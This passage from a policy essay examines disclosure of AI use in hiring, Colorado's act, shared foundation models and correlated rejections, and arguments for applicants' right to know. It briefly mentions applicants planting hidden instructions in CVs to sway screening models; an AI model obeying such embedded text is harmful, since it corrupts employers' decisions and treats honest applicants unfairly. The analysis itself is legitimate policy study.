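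Teresa's chain could run the missing experiment cheaply by telling a random half of its 950 rejected applicants that a model had scored them and sending the other half the usual email. Both emails would give the same address for questions. The chain could then count how many people wrote back, what they asked for and how many outcomes changed. Colorado's duty to explain adverse outcomes will produce similar records from January 2027, but employers will hold them and have little reason to publish them.

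### How real notices differ

In most of these experiments, the message about the assessor was hard to miss. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci put it in a personal email and repeated it at the start of the interview. Irlenbusch and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their attention checks, whereas a real applicant who ignores a notice can still apply. The experiments therefore measure the effect on people who know about the assessor, and a law requiring notice has that effect only on people who read it. If one applicant in five reads a notice and it puts off a quarter of them, applications fall by 5%.

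The AI that people read about also varied a great deal.

| Experiment | The AI | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Avery and colleagues, web developer job | Scoring software from before ChatGPT | A hiring team |
| Avery and colleagues, recorded interviews | Scoring software trained on 125,000 rated interviews | A hiring team |
| Goergen and colleagues | An unspecified "AI" or "algorithm" | A person |
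| Dargnies and colleagues | A statistical prediction | A manager |
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | GPT-4o | A person, or a mixture |
| Jabarian and Henkel | A language model that interviewed but didn't judge | A recruiter |

Only Irlenbusch and colleagues tested how people react when a foundation model will judge them, and they did so with an artificial job and a £16 prize. People may not care whether they are judged by a statistical formula or by GPT-4o. But the stereotype that Goergen and colleagues found, that machines value only logic, may be weakening quickly as more people chat with models that seem to understand feelings.

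The experiments also don't show what happens when every employer posts a notice. An applicant put off by one disclosure could look for an employer that made none, but a general duty to disclose would remove that option. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* distinguishes dislike of AI, which may fade, from jobseekers' expectations about how AI affects their chances, which may last. One of those expectations was about how many rivals they would face. If AI lets an employer consider 1,000 applicants as easily as 50, people who expect more competition are probably right, and getting used to the notices won't change that.

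## Knowing which model is behind the product

Suppose the supermarket chain Teresa applied to is in Denver, and in 2027 it tells her in a rejection email that a model scored her CV. She asks and learns that the chain uses a hiring platform called Sorted (an invented name). She still doesn't know which foundation model Sorted sent her CV to, or which version of it.

Most notice laws don't require disclosure of the model behind a product. New York, California and Ontario don't even require an employer to name the product. Colorado's new act does, on request, so it is a good test of how much disclosure the law requires.

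### What Colorado would tell her

In Colorado, a rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name, its developer and, "if applicable", its version number. The chain might reply that the tool was Sorted, version 8, made by Sorted Inc. Whether that answer is complete depends on what counts as the tool and who counts as its developer.

The Colorado General Assembly defined the technology broadly enough that the foundation model could qualify by itself, since it processed Teresa's CV and generated a score that guided a decision. But the chain has never dealt with the foundation model, so it would naturally take "the tool" to mean the product it pays for.

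The definition of a developer is narrower. A company that makes a component counts only if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted for that component to be part of a tool covered by the act. It doesn't count if the vendor built the component in without the company's actual knowledge. Whether the model's maker is a developer therefore depends largely on how Sorted got the model.

| How Sorted got the model | Does the model's maker count as a developer? | Does Teresa learn the model's name? |
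|---|---|---|
| Opened an online account and never mentioned hiring | No | Only if Sorted volunteers it |
| Signed a contract that mentions screening candidates | Probably | Perhaps |
| Downloaded a free model and runs it on its own servers | Almost certainly not | Only if Sorted volunteers it |

Even in the middle case, the model's name could fail to reach Teresa. The chain must give her these details only to the extent that it receives them from the developer, and the developer must give the chain whatever it reasonably needs to answer people like her. Each duty refers to the other, so if Sorted thinks the act concerns only its own product, it can leave out the foundation model, and the chain won't have the name to pass on.

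Sorted could also withhold the name as a trade secret, as long as it tells the chain it has withheld something. The chain must tell Teresa if it withholds a trade secret itself, but the act doesn't clearly require it to tell her that Sorted withheld one.

She will probably get "Sorted, version 8" and nothing more, unless the attorney general's final rules require more. The version number won't help her, because it describes the platform. Sorted could change the model inside three times and still call the product version 8.

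### Ten employers, one judgment

The model's name would matter most to Teresa if employer after employer turned her down. Suppose she is an average applicant and applies to ten employers, each of which screens out 70% of applicants. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten screen her out is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%. If they all use the same model with the same criteria and cut-off, they will all make the same decision, and the chance is 70%.

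| Separate judgments behind the ten employers | Chance that all ten screen her out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 1 | 70% |

In every row, applicants pass three of ten screenings on average. But when all ten employers rely on the same judgment of each applicant, 30% of applicants pass every screening and the rest pass none.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan described this as a common worry about "algorithmic monoculture", their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues extended the idea to systems that only share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They also proposed measuring the harm by dividing the rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected by chance alone. That ratio is about 25 in the table's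 last row.

The researchers expected shared components to raise the ratio. Shared training data reliably did, but shared foundation models gave mixed results. Much depended on how they adapted the model to each task. Retraining only the final layer produced more uniform failures than retraining the whole model. So two products built on one foundation model won't necessarily reject the same people, although a vendor that only writes a prompt hasn't changed the model.

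The best evidence from real hiring is Bommasani and colleagues' later study of pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, but ten would have been enough if the models had been independent. By contrast, when other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched chance. The pymetrics software scored games rather than CVs, and nobody knows whether the people it rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs.

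Ten employers using ten different foundation models wouldn't give Teresa ten independent judgments either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models from a set of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

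In the 2025 study's simulated labour market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those CVs were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of the gap is unfair.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested newer models on hiring. They gave ten models from ten organisations a vacancy and two candidate profiles, and had each model choose between the candidates 20 times. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. Models with random preferences would exclude about 1% of candidates, and models that always agreed would exclude half. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw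 text predictor into an assistant, and 17.3% after it.

Most of that increase came from the finished models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would want. The difference by age is harder to defend. The models excluded 20.1% of candidates when their graduation dates suggested they were 45 or over, and 14.5% when the dates on the same profiles suggested they were 35 or under. The profiles were short and structured, so real CVs might produce different figures.

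In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the fear of exclusion is overdone. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms employers use. A shared ranking also doesn't shut out the runner-up, who heads the second employer's list once the first employer has hired the top candidate.

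Applying to more firms helps a jobseeker less when those firms use the same model. In a 2025 simulation, people who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to get a job as people who applied to one, when firms ranked applicants at random. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single shared algorithm could make bias easier to detect, since outcomes depend directly on one ranking. That works only if somebody knows the employers share it. They mention Kyle Behm, a jobseeker rejected by one firm after another. The rejections would have seemed unrelated until he learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

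### When the model changes

Even a correct model name can go out of date. Employ, for example, doesn't normally tell its customers when it switches models. Colorado's act will make vendors notify employers of updates that are likely to materially affect a tool's output, but nobody has to notify applicants.

The model may change without the vendor choosing it. Model developers often sell access under a general name that always points to the newest version, alongside a dated name for one fixed version. A vendor that uses the general name can get a different model as soon as the developer releases one.

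In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of the CVs they assessed, which gives an idea of what switching models could do. Two versions of one model would probably agree more often, but their biases can still differ. Among Bone and colleagues' ten finished models, the penalty for being older ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training alone took IBM's Granite 4 from no age penalty to one of 10 points, and nearly removed a 7.1-point penalty against Black candidates in Google's Gemma 3. The Granite and Gemma comparisons are between a raw model and its finished form, not between two commercial releases, but a new release often includes new post-training.

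A bias audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Suppose an auditor tests Sorted in January and Sorted switches models in April. A New York employer, whose audit must be less than a year old, could keep publishing the January results until the following January, even though Sorted stopped using the tested model in April. If the audit report named the model and version, a reader could at least ask whether Sorted still used them.

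### How a name comes out

Privacy documents sometimes reveal who supplies the model. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles applicants' data for an employer needs the employer's authorisation before passing the data to another company, and many vendors publish a list of these companies, called "sub-processors". An applicant can also ask the employer who has received her data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that she is normally entitled to the recipients' names.

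But these lists name companies, not models. If Sorted reaches the model through a cloud provider, the list may show only the cloud provider. If it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, no other company receives the data, so the list shows nothing.

Some licences for downloadable models fill part of that gap. Meta requires companies that build products on its Llama models to display "Built with Llama" prominently, but they can do this in product documentation, which an applicant is unlikely to read. The Chinese company Moonshot AI requires similar credit for Kimi K2, but only from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Only the model's developer can enforce such terms, and it can waive them in a private agreement. Many other models come with the MIT or Apache licence, which requires credit only in copies of the software, so a vendor that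 runs the model on its own servers doesn't have to give any.

A tester can also recognise a model by what it writes. The tester puts the same few hundred difficult questions to the unknown model and to several known ones, then compares their wrong answers, since any good model will give the right ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

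Such a match is a strong hint but not proof, because a model trained on another's output can pick up its mistakes. The method also needs direct access to the model, which an applicant never gets. A score out of 100 also gives a tester much less evidence than a written answer.

The best documented case of a product's underlying model being identified involves a tool for programmers, who do have such access. In 2026 Cursor, which makes software for writing code, launched a model called Composer 2. *这就是Kimi* ("This Is Kimi"), by the Chinese technology outlet 硬核半导 (2026), reports that Cursor presented the model as its own, but that developers soon found it wasn't. Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Composer 2 doesn't judge anyone, but a hiring vendor could rename a model in the same way, and job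 applicants would have no way to check.

Cursor came up again in November 2026, in a report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who had spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models that anyone can download. They were worried about national security, but they describe the naming problem well. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products, and no one has to disclose where the model came from in any of them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

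IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

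Those figures are not evidence that the models judge anyone. But if a support summary left something out, that could affect the outcome of a guest's dispute, and the guest would not know which model wrote the summary. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

### Whether the name is worth having

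Most people could do nothing with the model's name. If the chain told Teresa that Qwen 3.5 had scored her CV, she couldn't find out how that model treats CVs like hers. She might even draw the wrong conclusion, since the same model with a different instruction from the vendor might have given her 86 instead of 71. A line about stock-control software would help her far more than the model's name.

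Vendors can also object that their choice of model is a trade secret that competitors would copy, and that naming it would help applicants write hidden CV instructions that work on that model. The second objection is somewhat persuasive, particularly against naming the exact version. But there are only a few popular models, and an applicant can test a hidden instruction on all of them.

The trade secret argument looks weaker given that Spark Hire names OpenAI in an FAQ. The name doesn't reveal the vendor's prompt, its test set or how it combines the marks, which make up most of its own work. Some vendors may mainly want to avoid telling customers that the AI they advertise as their own belongs to someone else.

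The model's name is more useful to people who can compare many cases. Suppose a journalist collects rejections from 200 applicants to 40 employers. The product names might point to six unconnected vendors, while the model names might show that four of those vendors use the same model. An auditor repeating a test, or an expert witness rescoring a claimant's CV for a court, needs the exact model version, and a product label such as "Sorted, version 8" doesn't provide it.

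In their pymetrics research, Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same model ID in different employers' records and found 42 models that served more than one company. In all, 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model, which no applicant could have worked out from rejection emails. The researchers add that the true number may be higher, because one model could appear under several IDs. A model's name is most useful when every company in the chain uses the same one.

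Under Colorado's act, an investigator may get that information even if Teresa never does. Vendors must keep version identifiers and records of changes for at least three years, and the attorney general can investigate based on a complaint like hers. But the act covers only the records a company needs to show that it complied. If Sorted is right that its duties stop at its own product, it may not have to keep a log of which foundation model scored her.

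## Are people owed this knowledge?

Teresa could find another job without ever learning that a model had scored her CV, so why should anyone have to tell her? The usual argument has five premises:

1. People should be able to correct or challenge judgments that matter to them.
2. They cannot challenge a judgment if they don't know it happened.
3. Telling them gives them that knowledge in practice.
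4. The costs of telling them do not outweigh the benefits.
5. Nothing else does the job without telling them.

If all five premises are true, companies should tell people when a model judges them. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and a premise that holds for a decision about a job may not hold for a decision about refunding a coat.

### Why single out models

Employers rarely have to explain how their staff judge applicants. If the owner of the haulage firm throws out Teresa's CV because he once had a bad driver from the same town, he doesn't have to tell her. A rule could make the supermarket chain disclose its model but leave him alone, even though he may well be the worse judge. Müller mentions the charge that this is a double standard, but he thinks nobody is asking for full transparency from machines, only for some justification, which people also demand of each other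 when the stakes are high.

The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, accepts that the rules should be the same and extends them to people. On this account, a right protects an important and widely shared interest by limiting what decision-makers may do, provided the burden is tolerable. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to put their interests to those who make the rules, adjust their behaviour in advance, and get mistakes corrected afterwards. Teresa might tell the chain that settling disputes on a night shift counts as supervising staff, learn the stock-control software before she applies, or point out that the platform had recorded her six years in the warehouse as two. Vredenburgh opens with an example that involves no computer, Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and never tell him the charge.

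Vredenburgh's argument helps Teresa less than it first appears to. It concerns institutions that people can't easily avoid, and Vredenburgh takes no position on how many hiring decisions the right covers. She treats one employer's decision about an application as less serious than a decision about credit, presumably because another employer may say yes.

There are better reasons for a rule specific to models. Applicants already assume that a person may glance at their CV and dislike it, so an employer that doesn't mention its recruiters misleads nobody. If it doesn't mention a model, applicants go on expecting a person, as the jobseekers in the Stanford experiment apparently did. The haulage owner's prejudice also makes Teresa lose one job, whereas a model's could affect her applications to every employer whose vendor uses it. A vendor can test a model by scoring her CV forty times with one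 fact changed, but a recruiter can't read it forty times and forget each reading. Vredenburgh argues that explanations are less burdensome to provide when an algorithm makes the decision, and concludes that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people.

The objection does show how a rule could backfire. If the duty applies only when an employer uses a model, the employer can avoid it by going back to recruiters who skim CVs. Requiring employers to say how they will choose, whether or not they use a model, would remove that incentive. "The owner reads every CV himself" is as useful to an applicant as "a model scores every CV", and takes no more effort to write.

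### Whether each person has to know

People can't themselves challenge a judgment they don't know about, but someone else may be able to do it for them. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) describes a 2008 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission acted against a credit provider that had reduced people's credit using an undisclosed scoring model. The model penalised them for spending on things like personal counselling. The regulator could act whether or not each customer knew about the model. Similarly, Derek Mobley is suing Workday on behalf of thousands of applicants, few of whom can know what its software did with their applications. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for the law to recognise a group right to contest AI systems.

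Someone has to find out about a judgement before anyone can challenge it. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2018 complaint against Facebook, in which the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that one of the company's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The organisation's lawyer explained that plaintiffs were hard to identify because "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

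One employer after another had rejected Kyle Behm before he learned by luck, from a friend, that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh concludes that most applicants in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers would never have complained. Even with the evidence, they would have struggled to see what was wrong unless someone explained why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

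Groups and regulators can also miss mistakes that an individual would easily spot. Suppose the chain's platform garbles the dates in two-column CVs, which affects 20 of the 1,000 applicants, spread evenly across ages, sexes and ethnic groups. A bias audit would miss the error, but any of the 20 could spot it in seconds if they saw what the platform had recorded, and one complaint might be enough to fix it for all of them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the same point about government AI, that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors.

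An Australian case shows how little individual information people may need. The government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the algorithm had handled their own case. But they had all received debt notices, so they knew there was a judgment to dispute. Publicity about how hiring models work would help Teresa much less, because her rejection email doesn't tell her that a model was involved.

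Knowing about a judgment isn't always enough to challenge it. In Washington, D.C., schools used a model to evaluate teachers so they could fire the worst, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) distinguishes explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying that decision, and argues that people need a justification to challenge it fully. Premise 2 therefore holds for individuals, but it shows only that knowledge is necessary.

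### Whether telling people works

The best-known attack on premise 3 predates foundation models. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examined laws that require a better-informed party, such as a lender or a doctor, to give standard information to someone facing an unfamiliar choice. They found hundreds of such laws in three American states and concluded from the research on them that the technique chronically fails. Legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to notice, read, understand and use it. These steps rarely all succeed. In a 2014 post about the book that followed, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

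Disclosure of model judgments has so far done poorly by this standard. Few New York employers posted the notices the city's law calls for, and trained students had trouble finding those that existed. Explanations sent after the outcome would also lose people at each step. Suppose the chain sends one to all 950 rejected applicants. If 60% open it, half of those understand it, one in ten of those find a mistake or an omission, and a third of those write back, the chain will hear from about nine people.

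Whether nine is a failure depends on what the message is for. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about information meant to improve complex choices, and a mortgage borrower who ignores a disclosure about interest rates may choose badly. Most people who receive an explanation of a rejection don't need to do anything with it. The explanation is for the few who have something to correct, and if the company has given the main reason accurately, they are the people most likely to spot the mistake. A notice on a careers page is much closer to what Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote about, because every applicant has to work out what to do with it.

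Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that simple information can work. Restaurants in Los Angeles County have to show a hygiene grade in the window, and the grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. "A model scored your CV and no person read it" is about as simple as a grade. It is less useful, though, because most rejected applicants can't choose a different method of selection, whereas diners can choose another restaurant. Someone who applies for 100 jobs might also receive 90 explanations, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people stop reading long before disclosures accumulate to that number.

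Other scholars accept much of this evidence but reject the conclusion. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the authors overreach by ignoring many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of their book, agrees that most people don't read the 49 disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing and are sensible not to. But he thinks each disclosure should be tested, rather than starting with a presumption against them all.

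Bubb also points out that disclosure can change what people do without informing them. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, calories per purchase fell by 6% on average, but a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories. Seeing the numbers may just have reminded people to think about their health. Something similar could happen with notices about AI. In some experiments, fewer people applied when they expected a model to judge them, but this doesn't mean they had learned anything about how the model works. If applications fall after an employer posts a notice, that is evidence that people saw the notice, but not that they understood it.

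The people who write back may not be those who would gain most. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure helps educated people more because they can find, interpret and use the information, while everyone shares the cost. If most of the nine replies come from graduates, the explanation may widen the gap between them and applicants like Teresa. Vredenburgh's remedy is free expert help, much as a caseworker helps someone through the welfare system. An adviser who saw many rejections could also notice patterns that no single applicant could. Advisers would make premise 3 more plausible, but they would cost far more than a sentence in an email.

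### What telling people costs

The main objection is still gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines it narrowly, as strategic behaviour that society doesn't want and that brings people good outcomes they haven't earned. By this definition, Teresa isn't gaming when she adds a mention of stock-control software she has used. Real gaming wastes applicants' time and makes the score less informative, so the employer either makes worse choices or has to screen people again.

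Citron and Pasquale also admit that some measures stop working once people know about them. If borrowers learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, those most desperate for a loan might be the first to make sure they had four. They reply that most signals in a credit score are hard to fake, since nobody can easily invent ten years of repayments. This reply works less well for CVs, where a false line is easy to add.

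Cofone and Strandburg focus mainly on the companies that make the objection. They argue that companies and public bodies that use algorithms to judge people are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own, as a mechanic does when recommending repairs. They also argue that a claim about gaming or trade secrets can be sincere or can hide bad work, and the public can't tell which by asking the company.

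Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants suit the logistics job. The model passes 50 people, of whom 45 are suitable, and the recruiter reads only those 50 CVs. The tool looks excellent to the recruiter because only five of the CVs come from unsuitable people. But it has also rejected 55 suitable people, whom the recruiter never sees. The chain may not mind for one vacancy, because it needs only one coordinator, but the 55 people do, and the public might too if every employer's tool did the same.

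Cofone and Strandburg propose that lopsided errors like these, or large differences in errors between social groups, should require a company to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. The first stage, publishing error rates, carries little risk because applicants can't use the rates to game the system and competitors can't use them to copy it. Later stages would depend on the audience, since applicants, the public and competitors want different information and would use it differently. A company might owe applicants the types of data it uses and show the rest only to a regulator or a court.

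This makes disclosure a matter of design instead of a yes-or-no choice. It also weakens the argument from gaming, because the risk of gaming gives a company no reason to hide how often its model is wrong. The weakest part is the idea that a private employer is the public's agent. A public hospital plainly is, but the haulage owner would say he hires drivers for himself.

Withdrawal is harder to classify as a drawback of notices. In the experiments on telling applicants about AI, the effect on participation ranged from almost nothing to a fall of about a quarter. A chain with 1,000 applicants can lose some without difficulty, but a small firm with 30 might not be able to. Someone who withdraws because they wrongly believe that a model only values logic loses a chance of a job. But if Teresa withdraws because she objects to a machine judging her, and would object however well she understood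 it, then not telling her would only have kept her in a process that she would have refused. Opponents and supporters of notices can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether her withdrawal is a drawback or exactly what the notice is for.

Notices also cost employers money, and they cost small employers more per applicant because, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider note, most of the expense is fixed. If a lawyer charges $2,000 to draft the text, that is $2 per applicant for a chain with 1,000 applicants and about $67 for a haulage firm with 30. Several of the laws deal with this by exempting small employers.

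Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how one compares their burdens and benefits. If each of the 950 rejected applicants spends 20 seconds on an explanation, they lose more than five hours between them so that nine people can write back. Someone who compares totals might think this is not worthwhile. Vredenburgh uses a different test, in which a rule's burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the rule. Nobody has much of a complaint about losing 20 seconds, and the person whose employment dates the platform garbled has a serious one, so the explanation passes.

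### Audits, liability and bans

Even if telling people is cheap and works fairly well, an audit might work better. Suppose the model misjudges 50 of the 1,000 applicants, and an audit leads the vendor to fix the causes of 30 of those mistakes. That helps 30 people without their having to read anything. If the chain sends explanations instead, and five of the nine replies reveal a real mistake, it helps five people. On these numbers, a legislature that could require only one should choose the audit.

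A country can both audit AI systems and give individuals rights, and some people may still have mistaken scores after an audit. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems, which American proposals had mostly focused on. They model this right on due process, the principle that a government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them.

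"The Right to Contest AI" sorts ways of contesting a decision along two lines. A law can set precise rules, such as a reply within 30 days, or a looser standard, such as a fair review. It can also concentrate on procedure or give people substantive rights to a particular result. Credit card disputes, one of the systems the paper studies, show how much contesting a decision depends on knowledge, because the cardholder starts with a statement that lists every charge, while an applicant judged by an AI model has no equivalent.

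Citron and Pasquale also want both oversight by regulators and protections for individuals. They propose that the FTC should be able to test scoring systems, and that systems used for important decisions such as hiring should need a licence and regular audits. The protections for individuals include an audit trail that records how the system reached each score, and a way to see how a different history would have changed it. They admit that American constitutional law doesn't impose due process on private scoring companies, but they ask legislators to adopt the values of due process anyway. They want individuals to be notified partly because a regulator has difficulty investigating a scoring system it has never heard of.

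Liability has the same weakness. A company that expects to pay for its mistakes will make fewer, but someone has to discover a mistake before anyone can sue. Katyal suggests relying more on whistleblowers and on impact statements that companies write themselves, because legislators have been reluctant to act. But the article presents its best-known whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, who revealed how Cambridge Analytica had used millions of Facebook profiles, as one of the few people in technology who have taken the legal risk of speaking out.

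A ban, by contrast, could protect people without telling them anything. If the law forbade employers to use models to rank CVs, and they obeyed, no applicant would need a notice. It would also remove everything the models did well, including finding suitable people a tired recruiter would have missed. A narrower ban, for example on marking people down for medical leave, would lose much less, but enforcing it would again depend on somebody finding out when it was broken.

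Requiring disclosure can also get in the way of stronger protections. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that legislators who have required a disclosure may feel they have dealt with the problem. Colorado replaced a duty of reasonable care with duties that are mostly about disclosure, but this isn't a clear example because the first act was being challenged in court. Even so, reasonable care by the vendor would have protected Teresa more than an email about its failure to take that care.

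### Which premises rest on evidence

People who disagree about the conclusion may be disagreeing about facts, about values, or about what they want disclosure to achieve.

| Premise | What it rests on | What could change someone's mind |
|---|---|---|
| People should be able to challenge judgments that matter | Values, including which judgments matter | No measurement, though showing that one rejection costs little would narrow its scope |
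| They can't challenge what they don't know about | Logic for one person, evidence for groups | How often regulators find mistakes that no affected person reported |
| Telling them gives them the knowledge | Evidence | A test of what applicants understand after a real notice or explanation |
| The costs don't outweigh the benefits | Evidence for the size of each, values for the weights | Employers' records of withdrawals, false claims and corrected mistakes |
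| Nothing else does the job | Evidence, once people agree on what the job is | A comparison of audited tools with and without disclosure |

Evidence on premise 3 could do the most to change the argument, but there is very little of it. Premise 5 is probably false if the goal is to reduce the total number of mistakes, because audits should do more. If the goal is to let each person argue their own case, premise 5 is close to true, and a ban is the only exception.

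### The secret fair judge

All five premises treat knowledge as something people use. Suppose Teresa has no use for it. The chain's model makes no mistakes, ignores everything it ought to ignore, and ranks her exactly where an ideal panel of recruiters would have. She was never going to get the job. Does she have a complaint if nobody tells her that the model exists?

If disclosure matters only because it prevents bad outcomes, the chain doesn't owe it to Teresa, since it would have hired the same person whether or not it told her. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) distinguishes several things people might mean by such a right, and argues that in most cases and for most kinds of explanation it doesn't exist. Somebody could agree and still think the chain owes Teresa the fact that a model judged her, which is much less than an explanation.

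One response is that nobody in Teresa's position could know that the model was fair. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over people has to meet a publicity requirement, meaning that people must be able to widely know about it and challenge it, according to MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*. A model that judges people without their knowledge fails this requirement however good its decisions are. But this objection may still rest on the worry that unchecked power goes wrong, which the example has ruled out. Suppose, then, that an auditor whom everyone trusts has tested the model and vouches for it.

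Vredenburgh's account still gives Teresa a complaint, because a correct score of 71 doesn't tell her how to get 86 next time, and people can't plan around rules they have never seen. This is a good argument, but it again depends on the knowledge being useful, so it no longer applies if Teresa retires the following week. Citron and Pasquale write of the "threats to human dignity" from pervasive, secret and automated scoring, which seems like a complaint she could still have after retiring. But most of their argument is about arbitrary and inaccurate scores, and that part doesn't apply to a flawless model.

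Legal theorists have had a similar argument about courts. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* sets out utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of why people should be able to contest what an AI contributes to their case. A utilitarian who cares only about results would see nothing wrong in Teresa's example. Someone who thinks dignity requires giving her a say would object even if her say could never have changed the result. A relational theorist would ask how the procedure treats her as a member of the community, and a company that hides its procedure from the people it judges isn't treating them as equals.

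Students accept anonymous examiners, and scholars accept anonymous reviewers, without feeling wronged. They don't know who is judging them, but they know that somebody is, and roughly by what standard. This suggests that Teresa's complaint about the secret fair model is that she doesn't know it judged her, rather than that she doesn't know its name.

Teresa's complaint is weaker if the chain's advertisement says "we do not disclose how we choose" and she applies anyway. She knows no more about the model, but the chain hasn't let her believe that a person would read her CV. The complaint is stronger if she can't go elsewhere, because a benefits office is judging her or because every employer in town uses the same model. If the chain is one employer among many, the complaint is real but small, roughly as serious as complaints about other things that companies let people believe because it is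 convenient. She would have the same complaint if no machine were involved and the chain had drawn 50 CVs out of a hat, then thanked her for an application it had "considered carefully".

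## What developers, vendors and deployers should each reveal

If the companies do owe Teresa an account of how a model judged her, none of them could write all of it alone. The model developer knows how its model tends to fail, but not that Sorted uses it to rank logistics coordinators. Sorted has the prompt and the test results. The supermarket chain knows who Teresa is, what the recruiter did and how her application ended.

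| Statement to Teresa | Model developer | Sorted | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model can give the same CV different scores" | Yes, as a general warning | Yes, with figures from its own tests | Only if Sorted has told it |
| "Adding stock-control software would have raised your score" | No | Yes, if it has rescored her CV | Only if Sorted has told it |
| "This version of the model scored you" | Only if somebody can match her to a request | Yes, if it kept a log | Only if Sorted has told it |
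| "Nobody read your CV" | No | Probably, from the recruiter's clicks | Yes |

None of the three could honestly write "your age made no difference". The developer has never tested the model on this vacancy. Sorted may delete dates of birth and instruct the model to ignore age, but the CV still shows when Teresa left school. The chain can only repeat Sorted's assurance, and applicants may trust it more because it comes from a company they know. At most, they could truthfully write that Sorted tested the tool on a certain number of CVs and found a difference by age of a certain size.

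Developers' ignorance of how customers use their models is partly their own choice. OpenAI required customers to register their applications until November 2022, when it began monitoring for violations instead, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Reviewing every product again would be a huge job, but a sign-up form could still ask whether a product will assess people for jobs, homes or loans. A developer that received a "yes" could, however, lose Colorado's exemption for unknowing component makers.

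### What the companies must tell each other

Section 1702 of Colorado's act applies from 1 January 2027. It requires a vendor like Sorted to give each employer:

- the tool's intended uses, and the harmful or inappropriate uses Sorted knows about
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as Sorted knows them
- its known limitations, and when not to use it
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review
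- the information the employer needs to answer applicants.

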